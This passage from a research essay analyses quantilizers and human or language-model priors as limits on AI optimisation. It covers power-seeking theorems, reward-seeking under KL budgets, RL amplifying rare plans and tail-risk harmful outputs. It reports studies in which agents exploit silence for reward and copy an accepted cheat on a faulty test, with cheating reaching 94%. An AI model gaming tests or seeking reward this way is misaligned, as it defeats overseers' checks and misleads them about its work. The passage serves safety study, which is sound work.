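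Another commenter agreed that a random short plan would be disastrous, but for a different reason. The shortest plan for a very hard goal is often a description of how to search for a plan. Most of the short plans that succeed would therefore amount to "run this strange program on your computers and do what it says", and the program would build a powerful AI. The commenter thought this made the argument nearly circular, since it used a dangerous AI to show that AI is dangerous. They also thought such spaces of programs were a poor guide to how AI will develop in practice.

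Bensinger answered that this only adds a step to the explanation of how a random plan destroys the world, and that it hardly matters whether the step involves an AI. The commenter has a point about the case against AI in general, but the objection implies a bigger problem for a threshold sampler with this prior, because most of the plans that pass would build a maximiser.

### Whether AI systems draw plans this way

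Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objected that one can describe any training process as drawing at random from some prior. He argued that to reach Bensinger's conclusion, one has to say which prior, and how it differs from the one behind human learning. Pope saw no reason to think that a prior based on the length of plans in a formal language describes how neural networks learn.

Another commenter asked, "Isn't it enough that they do differ?" and thought that an arbitrary prior was unlikely to produce the kinds of plans that people make. Pope replied that people also differ in how they learn from experience but don't become alien to one another, and that training on text by people should make a network's tendencies somewhat more human. A third commenter wanted Bensinger to restate the argument to say that biology and culture have shaped the distribution that human plans come from, and that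 an AI's distribution will differ from it far more than any two people's distributions differ from each other. This commenter also thought that the burden of proof is on anyone who expects things to go well.

Pope is right that knowing a prior is unlike ours doesn't tell us whether d is larger than s. The others can still argue that relying on a prior nobody has examined would be reckless, which is a good reason for caution but not for confidence that everyone will die.

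One commenter in the discussion also pointed to a closer link between training and sampling, citing evidence that ordinary training produces much the same networks as setting a network's weights at random, testing it, and starting again until one happens to score well. This random procedure is a threshold sampler whose "plans" are whole networks and whose prior is the distribution of the random starting weights. The prior favours simple behaviour in some sense, but simplicity in a network's weights is not the same as a short plan in a formal language.

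Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares arguments like Bensinger's with a creationist argument about proteins. Creationists count the possible proteins, note that hardly any of them work, and conclude that evolution could not have found one. This ignores that evolution modifies proteins that already work. The proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% alike, so evolution did not have to find the second from scratch. Similarly, AI developers start from existing systems and from data that people produced. The number of possible hostile minds would matter only if developers were picking a mind at random.

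An agent that samples from a uniform prior, however, does draw plans at random, so counting plans is the right way to predict what it does. Gyges's criticism applies when someone extends the result to systems that work differently. In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, Turner (2026) makes a related argument against the claim that instrumental convergence is simply a fact about the space of possible plans. Turner does not argue that powerful AI is safe, only that predicting a bad outcome requires an assumption about how an AI tends to select plans. The formula's s and d are likewise undefined until a prior assigns weights to the plans.

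### The power-seeking theorem

Alexander Turner and several colleagues had proved the best-known formal result about instrumental convergence in 2021, and Turner and Prasad Tadepalli had proved a more general form in 2022. The later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrates the theorem with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost catches him at once. If he goes right, he survives and can get either a cherry or an apple. A utility function gives each of the three outcomes a number, and a decision rule turns those numbers into a probability for each outcome.

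The theorem does not assume that any particular utility function is likely. It takes one, such as 10, 5 and 0, and considers every way of reassigning those numbers to the outcomes. Here there are six. Call the smaller set of outcomes A (the ghost) and the larger set B (the two fruits). B contains two copies of A, because the ghost can swap places with either fruit. More generally, if B contains n copies of A, then for every utility function

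(reassignments that make B likelier than A) ≥ n × (reassignments that make A likelier than B).

"Tends to seek power" is shorthand for this inequality. Power here means the ability to reach many outcomes. For example, Pac-Man has to stay alive to reach either fruit.

The proof works by swapping numbers. If an assignment of the numbers makes the agent prefer the ghost, swapping the ghost's number with the cherry's makes the agent prefer the cherry, and swapping it with the apple's instead makes the agent prefer the apple. Each assignment that favours the ghost therefore leads to two different ones that favour a fruit.

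The proof doesn't assume that the agent maximises. It only requires a decision rule that depends on the utilities and not on which outcomes have them, so that swapping the utilities of the ghost and a fruit also swaps their chances of being chosen. Turner and Tadepalli show that the result holds for agents that minimise utility, agents that draw a few options at random and take the best, satisficers that choose uniformly at random among acceptable options, and quantilizers with a uniform prior. A uniform prior gives the ghost and the cherry the same weight, but any other prior gives some outcomes more weight than others, and those weights stay with the outcomes when the utilities are swapped.

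The table below gives the chance that the ghost catches Pac-Man. In the last two columns, the prior puts 98% of its weight on the ghost and 1% on each fruit. Each row covers two of the six assignments.

| Utility of the ghost | Maximiser | Threshold 3, uniform prior | Threshold 3, 98% on the ghost | Pass rate 0.5, 98% on the ghost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 50% | 99% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 50% | 99% | 98% |
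| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Average | 33% | 33% | 66% | 98% |

With a uniform prior, the sampler with a threshold of 3 favours a fruit in two assignments and is indifferent in the other four, so it never favours the ghost. On average, the ghost catches both the sampler and the maximiser one time in three, which is the ghost's share of the outcomes. With the other prior, the inequality fails. Pac-Man still survives under the fixed threshold when the ghost scores 0, because then only the fruits pass. The quantilizer chooses the ghost at least 96% of the time under every assignment, since it can at most double the 2% that the prior gives to the fruits.

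So the theorem doesn't cover quantilizers in general. Turner has conjectured that it extends to priors with enough weight on the larger set, but even that extension wouldn't cover priors with most of their weight on modest plans. Designers hope to get such priors by learning them from people. They can also avoid the theorem by judging plans on more than expected utility, as researchers working on aspiration-based agents propose.

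### Counting actions, outcomes and descriptions

The theorem's prior is uniform over outcomes, or over lotteries between outcomes, which is very different from a uniform prior over sequences of actions. An agent that presses buttons at random in Pac-Man soon runs into a ghost, whereas an agent that picks a final outcome at random and then steers towards it usually has to survive to reach it. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination.

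Their larger example is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with traps and treasure. After 1,000 steps, far more of the possible final screens are outside the first room than inside it, so an agent that picks a final screen at random nearly always leaves the room. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the room under any of the rewards they consider. They speculate that better training methods will be easier to direct towards many different outcomes, and that the theorem will therefore apply more strongly to those methods.

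A threshold can make choosing random actions more like choosing random outcomes. Most random sequences of button presses fail early, but if the agent accepts only sequences that collect a treasure from another room, every accepted sequence leaves the first room. Bensinger is right that a demanding goal filters out plans that never gain the abilities it requires. It doesn't follow that the remaining plans gain far more ability than they need, or that they use it against people.

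*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) criticises the 2021 version of the theorem, and much of the criticism carries over. One example replaces the agent's single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that agents tend to go there. Either this is a very easy way to make AI safe, or a sensible agent would see that these states are all much the same and wouldn't care how many there are. In the second case, counting states can't show that agents avoid an ordinary shutdown either.

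Dreamland shows that calling a sampler's prior "uniform" does not fully describe it. In the earlier example with one shutdown outcome and three that need resources, shutdown gets a quarter of the weight. If someone lists shutdown as 97 distinguishable outcomes, it gets 97%, even though only the list has changed. Designers who choose a uniform prior to avoid making a judgement about plans still make one when they decide which plans count as different.

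Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about a given agent from facts about reassigned utilities, because an agent acts on the utilities it has. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could also have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her. Adding more crimes to the list increases the share of reassignments under which he commits one, but does not make him any more likely to do so. This objection is fair for an agent whose values come from learning, but it does not apply to a sampler with a uniform prior, because each additional crime that passes the threshold takes a share of the probability.

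Thorstad also objects to the use of the word "power". In the theorem, an agent with power is in a good position to achieve its goals, whether it wants to take over the world or save the whales. That alone does not show that the agent would disempower humanity. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results do not prove that anyone will build such an agent, and that the results are no cause for concern if the agent's aims match human interests.

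The relation behind "tends to" does not always rank the options, because it can run in a circle. A commenter on Turner's summary of *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* gave an example with three options in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each under two out of three reassignments. The commenter proposed adding up the probabilities over all reassignments instead, much as the last row of the Pac-Man table does, and thought that many of the main results might survive. Another commenter found the theorem impressive but was unsure how to think about this kind of power-seeking. In the summary, Turner stands by the theorem as evidence about the default incentives of agents that care about outcomes, but calls the usual worries about utility maximisation subtly misguided.

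### Selection measured in bits

A different argument treats the strength of selection as an amount of information. A November 2021 post by itaibn0, listed on LessWrong's *Quantilization* page, argues that a quantilizer is in effect an optimiser with limited output. An optimiser that can write only n bits performs about as well as a quantilizer with a pass rate of 2⁻ⁿ, give or take a constant number of bits. A pass rate of q therefore corresponds to log₂(1/q) bits, the same number that measured "unnaturalness" in the burrito example. For a pass rate of one in a million, this is about 20 bits.

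The argument has two halves. First, if the prior favours short plans, the best plan that the optimiser can write in n bits has a weight of roughly 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantilizer with a slightly smaller pass rate will do at least as well. Second, the optimiser can imitate the quantilizer by using a fixed pseudo-random procedure to list plans drawn from the prior. About one plan in 2ⁿ is good enough for the quantilizer, so the first such plan should appear within a small multiple of 2ⁿ places, and the optimiser can give its position in about n bits. MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and was generally not satisfied with the idea, so itaibn0 regarded quantilizers as a failure too.

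But the effect of the bits depends on the prior. In the trading example from the start, one of 10,000 human trading plans crashes the market, and a pass rate of 1% allows a choice among 100 plans. If those 100 are drawn at random from human trading plans, the optimiser is doing best-of-N with N = 100, and it causes a crash about as often as the quantilizer does. If they are instead the 100 plans with the shortest descriptions, they may well include "crash the market", because that description is only three words long, in which case the optimiser will choose it every time.

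One half of the equivalence argument shows that a quantilizer can be as strong as the optimiser, but it assumes a prior under which every short plan is fairly likely. A prior based on human behaviour can give a short plan a tiny weight because people hardly ever follow it. The equivalence also covers only the agents' scores, so two agents can earn the same proxy reward even if one always chooses a particular harmful plan and the other rarely does.

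The hard goal in the earlier table shows how much a better prior would have to contribute. Successful plans have a total weight of about 10⁻¹², so finding one takes about 40 bits of selection. Harmful successes outnumber safe ones by a thousand to one. To make safe successes outnumber harmful ones by the same ratio, the prior has to shift the odds by a factor of a million, or about 20 bits. A test of whether a plan reaches the goal cannot supply any of those 20 bits, because both kinds of plan pass it.

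## Human behaviour and language models as the prior

Taylor suggested getting those bits from people, using a prior that gives each action the probability that a human would take it. Nobody has to list the dangerous plans, because people already avoid most of them, often for reasons they have never put into words.

### What a human prior offers

With a human prior, the bound compares the agent's average hidden harm with that of people. Designers can at least begin to estimate the average for people because insurers, courts and regulators keep records of the harm people do at work, while no such records exist for random programs.

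MIRI thinks this agent could be more useful than a digitised human, because the proxy reward steers it towards good results through plans that people seldom choose. The pass rate limits how unusual those plans can be, and the agent never chooses one that no person would. With q = 0.01, it does roughly as well as the best of a hundred human attempts. MIRI also reports Taylor's finding that quantilizers behave poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. If one human shift in 10,000 at a chemical plant ends in an explosion, an agent with q = 0.01 could cause an explosion in up to one shift in a hundred.

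The designers still have to decide which people to copy. A prior based on all traders includes fraudulent ones. Basing it on one careful trader avoids this, but she may be so predictable that there is little to select from. Suppose she makes the same trade 99.9% of the time, and the rest are slips and whims, half of which score higher than her usual trade. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks one of those higher-scoring slips or whims 5% of the time, and with q = 0.0005 it always does. Stricter selection therefore makes the agent less like the person whose judgement was supposed to make it safe.

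One remedy is to predict what she would do in slightly different circumstances, such as if her options were in a different order or she had just thought of a random word. This spreads the prior over plans that she could easily have followed. But in some variations, what she would do is a poor guide to what she should do now. For example, she would dress more warmly in a colder room than she should in this one.

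### The one-in-a-million dilemma

Suppose people cause a disaster once in a million attempts at some task. To succeed most of the time, a quantilizer needs a pass rate no higher than the human success rate. The pass rate in turn determines how much risk the bound permits.

| Human success rate | Pass rate q | Highest chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.5 | 2 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
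| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in a million | 10⁻⁶ | certainty |

If people succeed with probability s and cause a disaster with probability h, the limit is h/s. The guarantee is useful only when people succeed much more often than they cause disasters. For a task that people manage once in a million attempts, it gives no protection.

In the last row, a disaster is possible but not certain. If one person in a million finds a cure for some disease, an agent with q = 10⁻⁶ might follow that person's plan, and there may be nothing wrong with it. But a plan to falsify the trial results could be just as rare and score just as well, and the bound cannot rule it out.

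Taylor et al. (2016) describe the main problem with quantilizers in similar terms. Designers need a distribution from which a random action is safe and a random action from the top 1% probably solves the task. Some tasks allow both. For example, if people succeed at a task once in a hundred attempts and do serious harm once in a million, a quantilizer can make success likely while keeping the risk of serious harm at one in 10,000. The problem arises with tasks far beyond what people can do, which include many of the tasks for which people want powerful AI.

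### A language model as the prior

Nobody can write down the probability of every human action, but a language model learns to predict what people write, including their plans. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn considers using such a model as the prior. The designers would train it on human text, then prompt it with a statement that a good person wants to accomplish some task and is about to describe how. Each continuation the model generates would be a draw from the prior.

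With a single draw, the system is about as capable as a random good person. It is very unlikely to take over the world, but also to solve problems in quantum chemistry. Even this safety depends on the prompt working, because the model might write as someone who only thinks he is good. The designers could ask for an extremely capable person instead, which might raise the output to the best human level, but capable people can also do more damage. Jermyn's example is a biologist whose very useful invention also happens to make engineered pandemics more likely.

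Sampling many outputs and keeping the best one moves the system further from typical samples of the prior. The model might then simulate a biologist more capable than any now alive, or a real one having the best insight of their life. It might also simulate a deceptive AI pretending to be a good human biologist. Such a character is rare in the prior, but selecting for a very high score could favour it.

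Suppose the model plays a deceptive AI once in a million draws, and the AI character's plans solve the problem half the time. If the human characters solve it once in a hundred draws, about one accepted plan in 20,000 comes from the AI character. If they solve it once in a million draws, a third of the accepted plans do. This example assumes that the model can write better plans as an AI than as a person. A model that can't solve the problem won't solve it by playing a character who can, so the danger from deceptive characters should grow as models become more capable.

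Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer gains little over the model it draws from, because whatever makes it more powerful also makes it more dangerous. A thousand draws also take a thousand times as much compute as one and provide only about ten bits of selection, so he suspects that developers would do better to train a larger model for longer.

A commenter replied that quantilizers are supposed to be safer than systems that don't imitate anyone, but needn't be safer than the language model they sample from. The commenter also expected the trade-off between selection and safety to matter less than flaws in the training data. That seems right for easy tasks, where a few draws from the prior are enough. The point matters less for hard tasks, where the trade-off remains even if the prior has no such flaws.

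Another commenter proposed raising the model's standards gradually by training it on its own outputs, so that its idea of good biology research improves. Jermyn thought this might avoid a sudden jump from human-like characters to AI-like ones, but he could also imagine a continuous path from an average human to a very dangerous model. The bound also weakens with each round of training. If each round keeps the top 5% of outputs and the model learns to reproduce them exactly, a plan can become 20 times more likely per round, or 8,000 times after three rounds and 3.2 million times after five.

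### What an imitator cannot rule out

We have assumed so far that the model faithfully copies the people it learned from. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* why even an ideal learner would not. They study agents trained by reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts a system to earn more reward, but they limit each agent's KL divergence from an imitator of trusted people.

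The imitator holds a large collection of programs, each a guess about how the people choose their actions, and weights each program by how strongly it believes that guess. Shorter programs start with more weight, and a program gains weight when it predicts the people's actions well. The imitator averages the programs' predictions using these weights, and the resulting distribution over actions serves as P.

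Now take any program that predicts the people well, and add an instruction: once some event E has happened, do whatever earns the most reward. E might be the first email to the White House. If no such email appears in the training data, the original program and the altered one have predicted everything equally well, so the data give no reason to prefer either. Only length separates them. If the extra instruction takes Δ bits, then

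weight of the altered program ≥ 2^(−Δ) × weight of the original.

This holds for every program in the collection, so when E happens, the imitator assigns a probability of at least 2^(−Δ) to seeking reward, even if the people it imitates would never do so. An agent with a KL budget of about Δ bits can then follow the reward-seeking policy for the rest of its life, because it uses the budget only once, at the switch.

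Δ is the combined length of descriptions of the reward, the event E and a number used in the search for a good policy, plus a fixed amount of code for the search itself. It doesn't include the amount of training data. More data only means that more of the simple events have already occurred, so E has to be more complicated. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

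Ordinary training has a related weakness. It penalises a predictor heavily for giving a low probability to something a person then does, but hardly at all for giving a small probability to something no person would do. If that small probability is one in a million, it adds only about a millionth of a nat to the loss per prediction (a nat is about 1.44 bits). So a model can predict people very well and still give some probability to behaviour entirely unlike theirs.

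The theorem concerns a learner that nobody could build, and a real network may not contain anything like the altered programs. To test whether the reasoning still applies to real networks, the researchers trained an agent on top of Mixtral, a language model that had learned only to predict text. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation and Mixtral wrote the student's. A second model scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded. The agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

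With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and silence uses so little of the 256-token limit that the agent can collect this reward repeatedly. The agent used much of its budget at the start to establish the silence, and continuing it used very little. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more rewards. With 10 nats, it tried this with moderate success. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the original model's teaching to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

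A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the model does about once in 22,000 times (e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026). Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. This simple pattern was apparently more likely under the model than it is among people, and the agent learned it in training. The experiment shows that an agent can use a small budget to stop behaving like a human permanently, but it doesn't test the whole theory, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward.

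### Whether a density-ratio cap escapes the problem

A threshold sampler has a stricter limit than these agents because it caps the density ratio of every plan, whereas a KL budget limits only an average over plans.

Suppose the imitator gives reward-seeking exactly the minimum probability, 2^(−Δ), with Δ = 200. An agent with a KL budget of 10 bits could still seek reward about 5% of the time. A sampler with a pass rate of 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, would do so with a probability below 10⁻⁵⁷, because it can raise the probability of any plan by at most a factor of 2¹⁰.

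With Δ = 20, the minimum share is about one in a million. A sampler with q = 0.01 then seeks reward at most about once in 10,000 draws, but with q = 10⁻⁶ it could do so 95% of the time. This is the one-in-a-million dilemma again, except that the one-in-a-million probability comes from the imitator, and the people it imitates never cause the disaster.

In Mixtral's case, if the original model falls silent in one conversation in 22,000, a sampler with q = 0.01 does so in at most one in 220. That rate is tolerable for a rude teacher but too high for anything dangerous.

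So the result does not apply to the cap when the imitator's error is much smaller than q. Nobody knows how large that error is for a real model, and 2^(−Δ) is only a minimum for it. The bound also now limits the agent's harm relative to the imitator's harm, and the imitator may do much more harm than people do.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses gives it. Suppose one hypothesis about a trader gives selling a probability of 0.8 and holding 0.2, while another gives selling 0.7, holding 0.29 and crashing the market 0.01. The imitator then sells with probability 0.7, holds with probability 0.2 and never crashes the market. With the remaining probability of 0.1, it asks a person what to do.

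If the true description of the trader is among the leading hypotheses, which is very likely with suitable settings, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trader does. A threshold sampler that makes up to n draws from this imitator, and asks for help if none of them passes, therefore follows any plan at most n times as often as the real trader would.

The agent needs people on hand to help it. An earlier theorem shows that the cubes of its probabilities of asking for help have a finite sum over all time, so requests eventually become rare. A larger obstacle is that nobody knows how to build a practical version. Several separately trained models might stand in for the hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every relevant possibility.

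The later paper *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) keeps the mentor's help, but its idealised agent maximises expected reward nearly all the time instead of imitating the mentor. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes that a reward of −L, a very large loss, is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. If its predicted value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. For example, if L = 100 and the agent otherwise expects a value of 0.9, a 2% chance of permanent losses is enough for the mentor to take over.

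Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, and that its maximising part never triggers a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has. The mentor needs to know only one safe action and doesn't have to recognise every dangerous one. The guarantee protects against novelty without requiring a distribution over human plans, but it doesn't cover harm that takes a complicated description to identify. Like the imitator, the agent is a mathematical ideal that would need to be approximated.

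### Models after reinforcement learning

Mixtral had learned only to predict text. Developers have since trained the leading models heavily with reinforcement learning, so a sample from one of them is no longer a prediction of what a person would write.

How far reinforcement learning moves a model away from human behaviour depends partly on what the model did before training. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), models played text puzzles where they had to clear obstacles from an exit. Before any reinforcement learning, the researchers calculated how many groups of attempts would include at least one that used a new action and won. Across 400 training runs, this number predicted whether the model learned the action.

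Suppose a model makes 10,000 groups of eight attempts. An action that it uses successfully once in a thousand attempts will appear in about 80 groups, often enough for training to reinforce it, while one that succeeds once in a million attempts will probably never appear. Reinforcement learning therefore starts from the human-like prior but can make its rare plans common, much as repeated selection does, and longer training reaches rarer plans.

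If training makes a harmful plan R times as likely as it is among people, a threshold sampler can make it up to R/q times as likely. For example, a plan that people follow once in a million attempts could have a probability of one in a thousand after training and one in ten after sampling at q = 0.01. Developers also train models to avoid harm, which can make R much smaller than 1 for the harms they think of.

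Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful output remains after such safety training. They gave 313 harmful requests, without trying to bypass the training, to five models whose developers had trained them to refuse. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One most-likely answer | 10,000 random answers |
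|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Training had made harmful answers rare in most of these models but had not eliminated them. A sampler that scores answers by how fully they do what the user asked would rank a harmful answer above a refusal, so selection would favour these outputs. All five models are small, and the rates for leading models may be much lower. But even at a rate of one in a million, a model that answers a million queries a day would produce one harmful output a day on average, and sampling with q = 0.01 could raise that to a hundred. Wang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Expectations*, say one cause is that training usually maximises average reward, which does too little to prevent rare catastrophic outputs.

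Designers need rates like these to choose q, and estimating them now takes less sampling. Showing that a harmful answer has a probability below one in 10,000 normally takes about 30,000 harmless samples in a row. Angell and colleagues instead sample from a version of the model that they have deliberately made unsafe, then correct for how much likelier each answer is under that version. This let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses tests on 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst of up to 90,000. Both methods need a person or program that can recognise the harm.

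They also have to measure the probability of harm in the right context. Angell and colleagues found that innocently rewording a request could change that probability by several orders of magnitude. That is at least as large as the increase a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can cause, which is at most a factor of 100.

### A prior that changes with its context

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that what AI agents can see of their teammates' work strongly affects how often they cheat. The agents wrote code for problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions were not to write code that merely produced the tests' expected answers, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

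Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record held only honest work, 4% cheated. When it held a teammate's cheating submission labelled "accepted", 94% did. The model's weights and the rule against cheating were the same throughout.

Suppose a quantilizer draws code from this model and scores it by the number of visible tests it passes. Only code that cheats can pass them all, so it ranks highest. Even a very lenient pass rate of one half gives these results.

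| What the agent can see | Cheating under the prior | Cheating with q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from teammates | 7% | 14% |
| Only honest work | 4% | 8% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% | 100% |

Designers who had tested the model working alone would expect the agent to cheat at most 14% of the time. That bound would be correct for that context, but in a team the agent would cheat every time. A fixed threshold of passing every test would be worse, because the sampler would always cheat in all three contexts.

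Cheating rose even when the record contained no cheat. When Vaid told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents given an empty record and no such sentence. That sentence effectively states the threshold. A designer might well put the threshold in the prompt to get more passing plans from each batch of draws, but would then be sampling from a different and possibly much worse prior.

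Vaid suggests that agents copy the cheat because they treat the label as permission and because they can see from the record that the method works. Both reasons probably contribute. When an audit note reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. That is a large effect for one line, but most agents still cheated. People also break rules more readily after seeing others break them, so a perfect copy of human behaviour would have some of the same weakness.

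The size of the effect depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The experiments are also narrow, since every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

Drawing each plan in a fresh context removes much of the problem. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem came with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time. Context can also make the prior safer. When the record contained an unlabelled cheat, a warning from an honest teammate reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 out of 84 to 18. The timing of the warning matters, though, since 82% of agents in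 another experiment cheated despite a warning when the record already labelled the cheat as accepted.

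## Agents that act over many steps

The bound on harm covers a single draw. A trading agent could draw one plan in January and follow it all year, or draw a new one on each of the year's 250 trading days. Drawing daily can be far more dangerous, even with the same prior and pass rate.

### One draw or many

Suppose a plan has T steps. The prior probability of the whole plan is the product of the probabilities of its actions, each one given the actions before it:

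P(plan) = P(a₁) × P(a₂ | a₁) × … × P(a_T | a₁, …, a_T₋₁).

A quantilizer that samples whole plans can multiply this product by at most 1/q. If it instead samples afresh at each of T steps, it can multiply each factor by up to 1/q, and so the product by up to (1/q)ᵀ. With q = 0.1 and ten steps, the limit is 10 for sampling whole plans and 10¹⁰ for sampling at each step.

Suppose human traders sell heavily on one day in ten, at random, and ten days of heavy selling in a row crash the market. Heavy selling has the highest expected profit on any given day. Human traders cause a crash in one ten-day period out of ten billion. A quantilizer that draws ten-day plans with q = 0.1 causes a crash in at most one period out of a billion. A quantilizer that draws each day's action with q = 0.1 sells heavily every day, so it crashes the market in every period. Its owners would see nothing unusual in any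 single day's trades, because human traders also sell heavily on one day in ten.

Real traders don't choose each day's action independently. After nine days of heavy selling, most would stop to check how the market was responding. If the prior gives a tenth day of selling a probability of one in 10,000, the daily quantilizer sells on that day with probability at most one in 1,000. So 10¹⁰ is a worst case. But a network that learns the prior from people will have few examples of traders who have just sold heavily for nine days, so its prediction for the tenth will be largely a guess. Repeated selection tends to move the agent into such situations, where the prior is least reliable.

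Designers can keep the limit for the whole plan at 1/q by using a pass rate of q^(1/T) at each of the T steps. For an overall pass rate of 0.1 over ten steps, the agent would draw from the top 79% of actions at each step. For an overall pass rate of 0.01 over a trading year, it could reject only the worst 1.8% of actions each day.

Drawing whole plans also gains little when a task is long. Suppose the expected profits of the actions available each day follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1,000, and choices on different days are unrelated. Good and bad choices mostly cancel over 250 days, so the standard deviation for year-long plans is only about $16,000. Drawing from the top 10% of year-long plans adds about $28,000 to the year's profit, while drawing from the top 10% of actions each day adds about $439,000. To gain as much by drawing whole plans, the designers would need a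 pass rate of about 10⁻¹⁶⁹, which no one would knowingly choose. Real plans vary more than this because a skilful trader tends to be skilful every day, so drawing whole plans gains more than in this example.

MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. In this example, one way of sampling loses most of the profit and the other most of the protection.

### Harm that adds up and harm that depends on a sequence

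Taylor looked at one kind of repeated game in which fresh draws are safe. The rounds are independent, and both the proxy reward and the hidden cost are sums over the rounds. If the cost of round t depends only on the action in that round, then

E_A[c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ (E_P[c₁] + … + E_P[c_T])/q.

The expected harm is at most 1/q times the prior's, however many rounds there are. This holds even if the same flaw in the proxy reward affects every round, as when an agent overlooks the same small fee on every trade, because the expected harms from each round add up whether or not the harms are related.

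The crash after ten days of selling violates the assumption. Selling on any one of the ten days does no harm without the other nine, so nobody can assign the cost to a particular day. When the costs of different rounds depend on each other in this way, the limit is (1/q)ᵀ again.

A small average harm per round can add up to a large risk over time. Suppose human traders take an irreversibly disastrous action on one day in a million. A daily quantilizer with q = 0.01 may take such an action as often as one day in 10,000.

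| Trading days | Chance of disaster, human traders | Highest chance, daily quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.025% | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 63% |

Drawing the plan for all 10,000 days at once would give no better guarantee, since a hundred times 1% is 100%. When a single action can cause the harm, the length of the task matters more than how often the agent draws.

### Plans and luck

An agent can choose one action at a time and still follow the whole-plan distribution. In *Scalable Soft Optimization*, Kolb describes how. At each step, the agent chooses action *a* with probability proportional to

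P(*a* | history) × Pr(U ≥ τ | history, *a*).

The second factor is the chance of reaching the threshold if the agent takes this action and then samples its later actions from the prior. As long as only the agent's actions affect the result, this procedure gives each plan the same probability as sampling the whole plan at once.

A satisficing agent has to keep track of what it has already earned. A trader aiming for a million dollars needs only a small gain if they have $990,000 in November, but has to do something drastic if they have $200,000. A maximiser can ignore past profits, because they don't change which action adds the most from now on.

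The procedure no longer works when luck affects the result. Suppose half of all years are good for the market, and 10% of the prior's plans earn a million dollars in a good year. In a bad year, the only plan that earns a million is to crash the market, which is one in a million of the prior's plans. Overall, about 5% of draws from the prior succeed, so the designers might expect no plan to become more than 20 times likelier than under the prior. But in every bad year the agent chooses the crash, because no other plan can still succeed. It therefore crashes the market in about half of all years, roughly 500,000 times as often as people would.

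In the distribution the agent is trying to reproduce, nearly all the successful years are good ones, but the agent can't choose the year. Kolb says that such an agent takes too much risk in some situations and too little in others. Taylor's quantilizer avoids the problem by sampling a complete policy before anyone knows what the year will be like. It scores each policy, which includes instructions for both good and bad years, by its expected reward. Kolb thinks it isn't feasible to split the choice of policy into separate choices of action.

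### A limit on time spent in each state

Limiting how often the agent gets into each situation can also help protect against hidden harm. In two posts on 12 April 2018, Vanessa Kosoy worked out the best policy under such a limit and called it the *quantilal policy*. She used a finite Markov decision process, which consists of states, a reward for each state, and the chances of moving between states under each action.

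Kosoy assumes that the hidden cost has the same form as the reward. Each state *s* has an unknown penalty c(s), zero or more, that counts against the agent at every step it spends there. The designers know only that the average penalty is at most k for an agent that follows the prior. Let Z_P(s) be the share of time that such an agent spends in state *s*, and Z_A(s) the share for the agent they are designing, with later steps counting for less. If r is the highest value of Z_A(s)/Z_P(s) over all the states, then

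Σ Z_A(s)c(s) ≤ r × Σ Z_P(s)c(s) ≤ rk.

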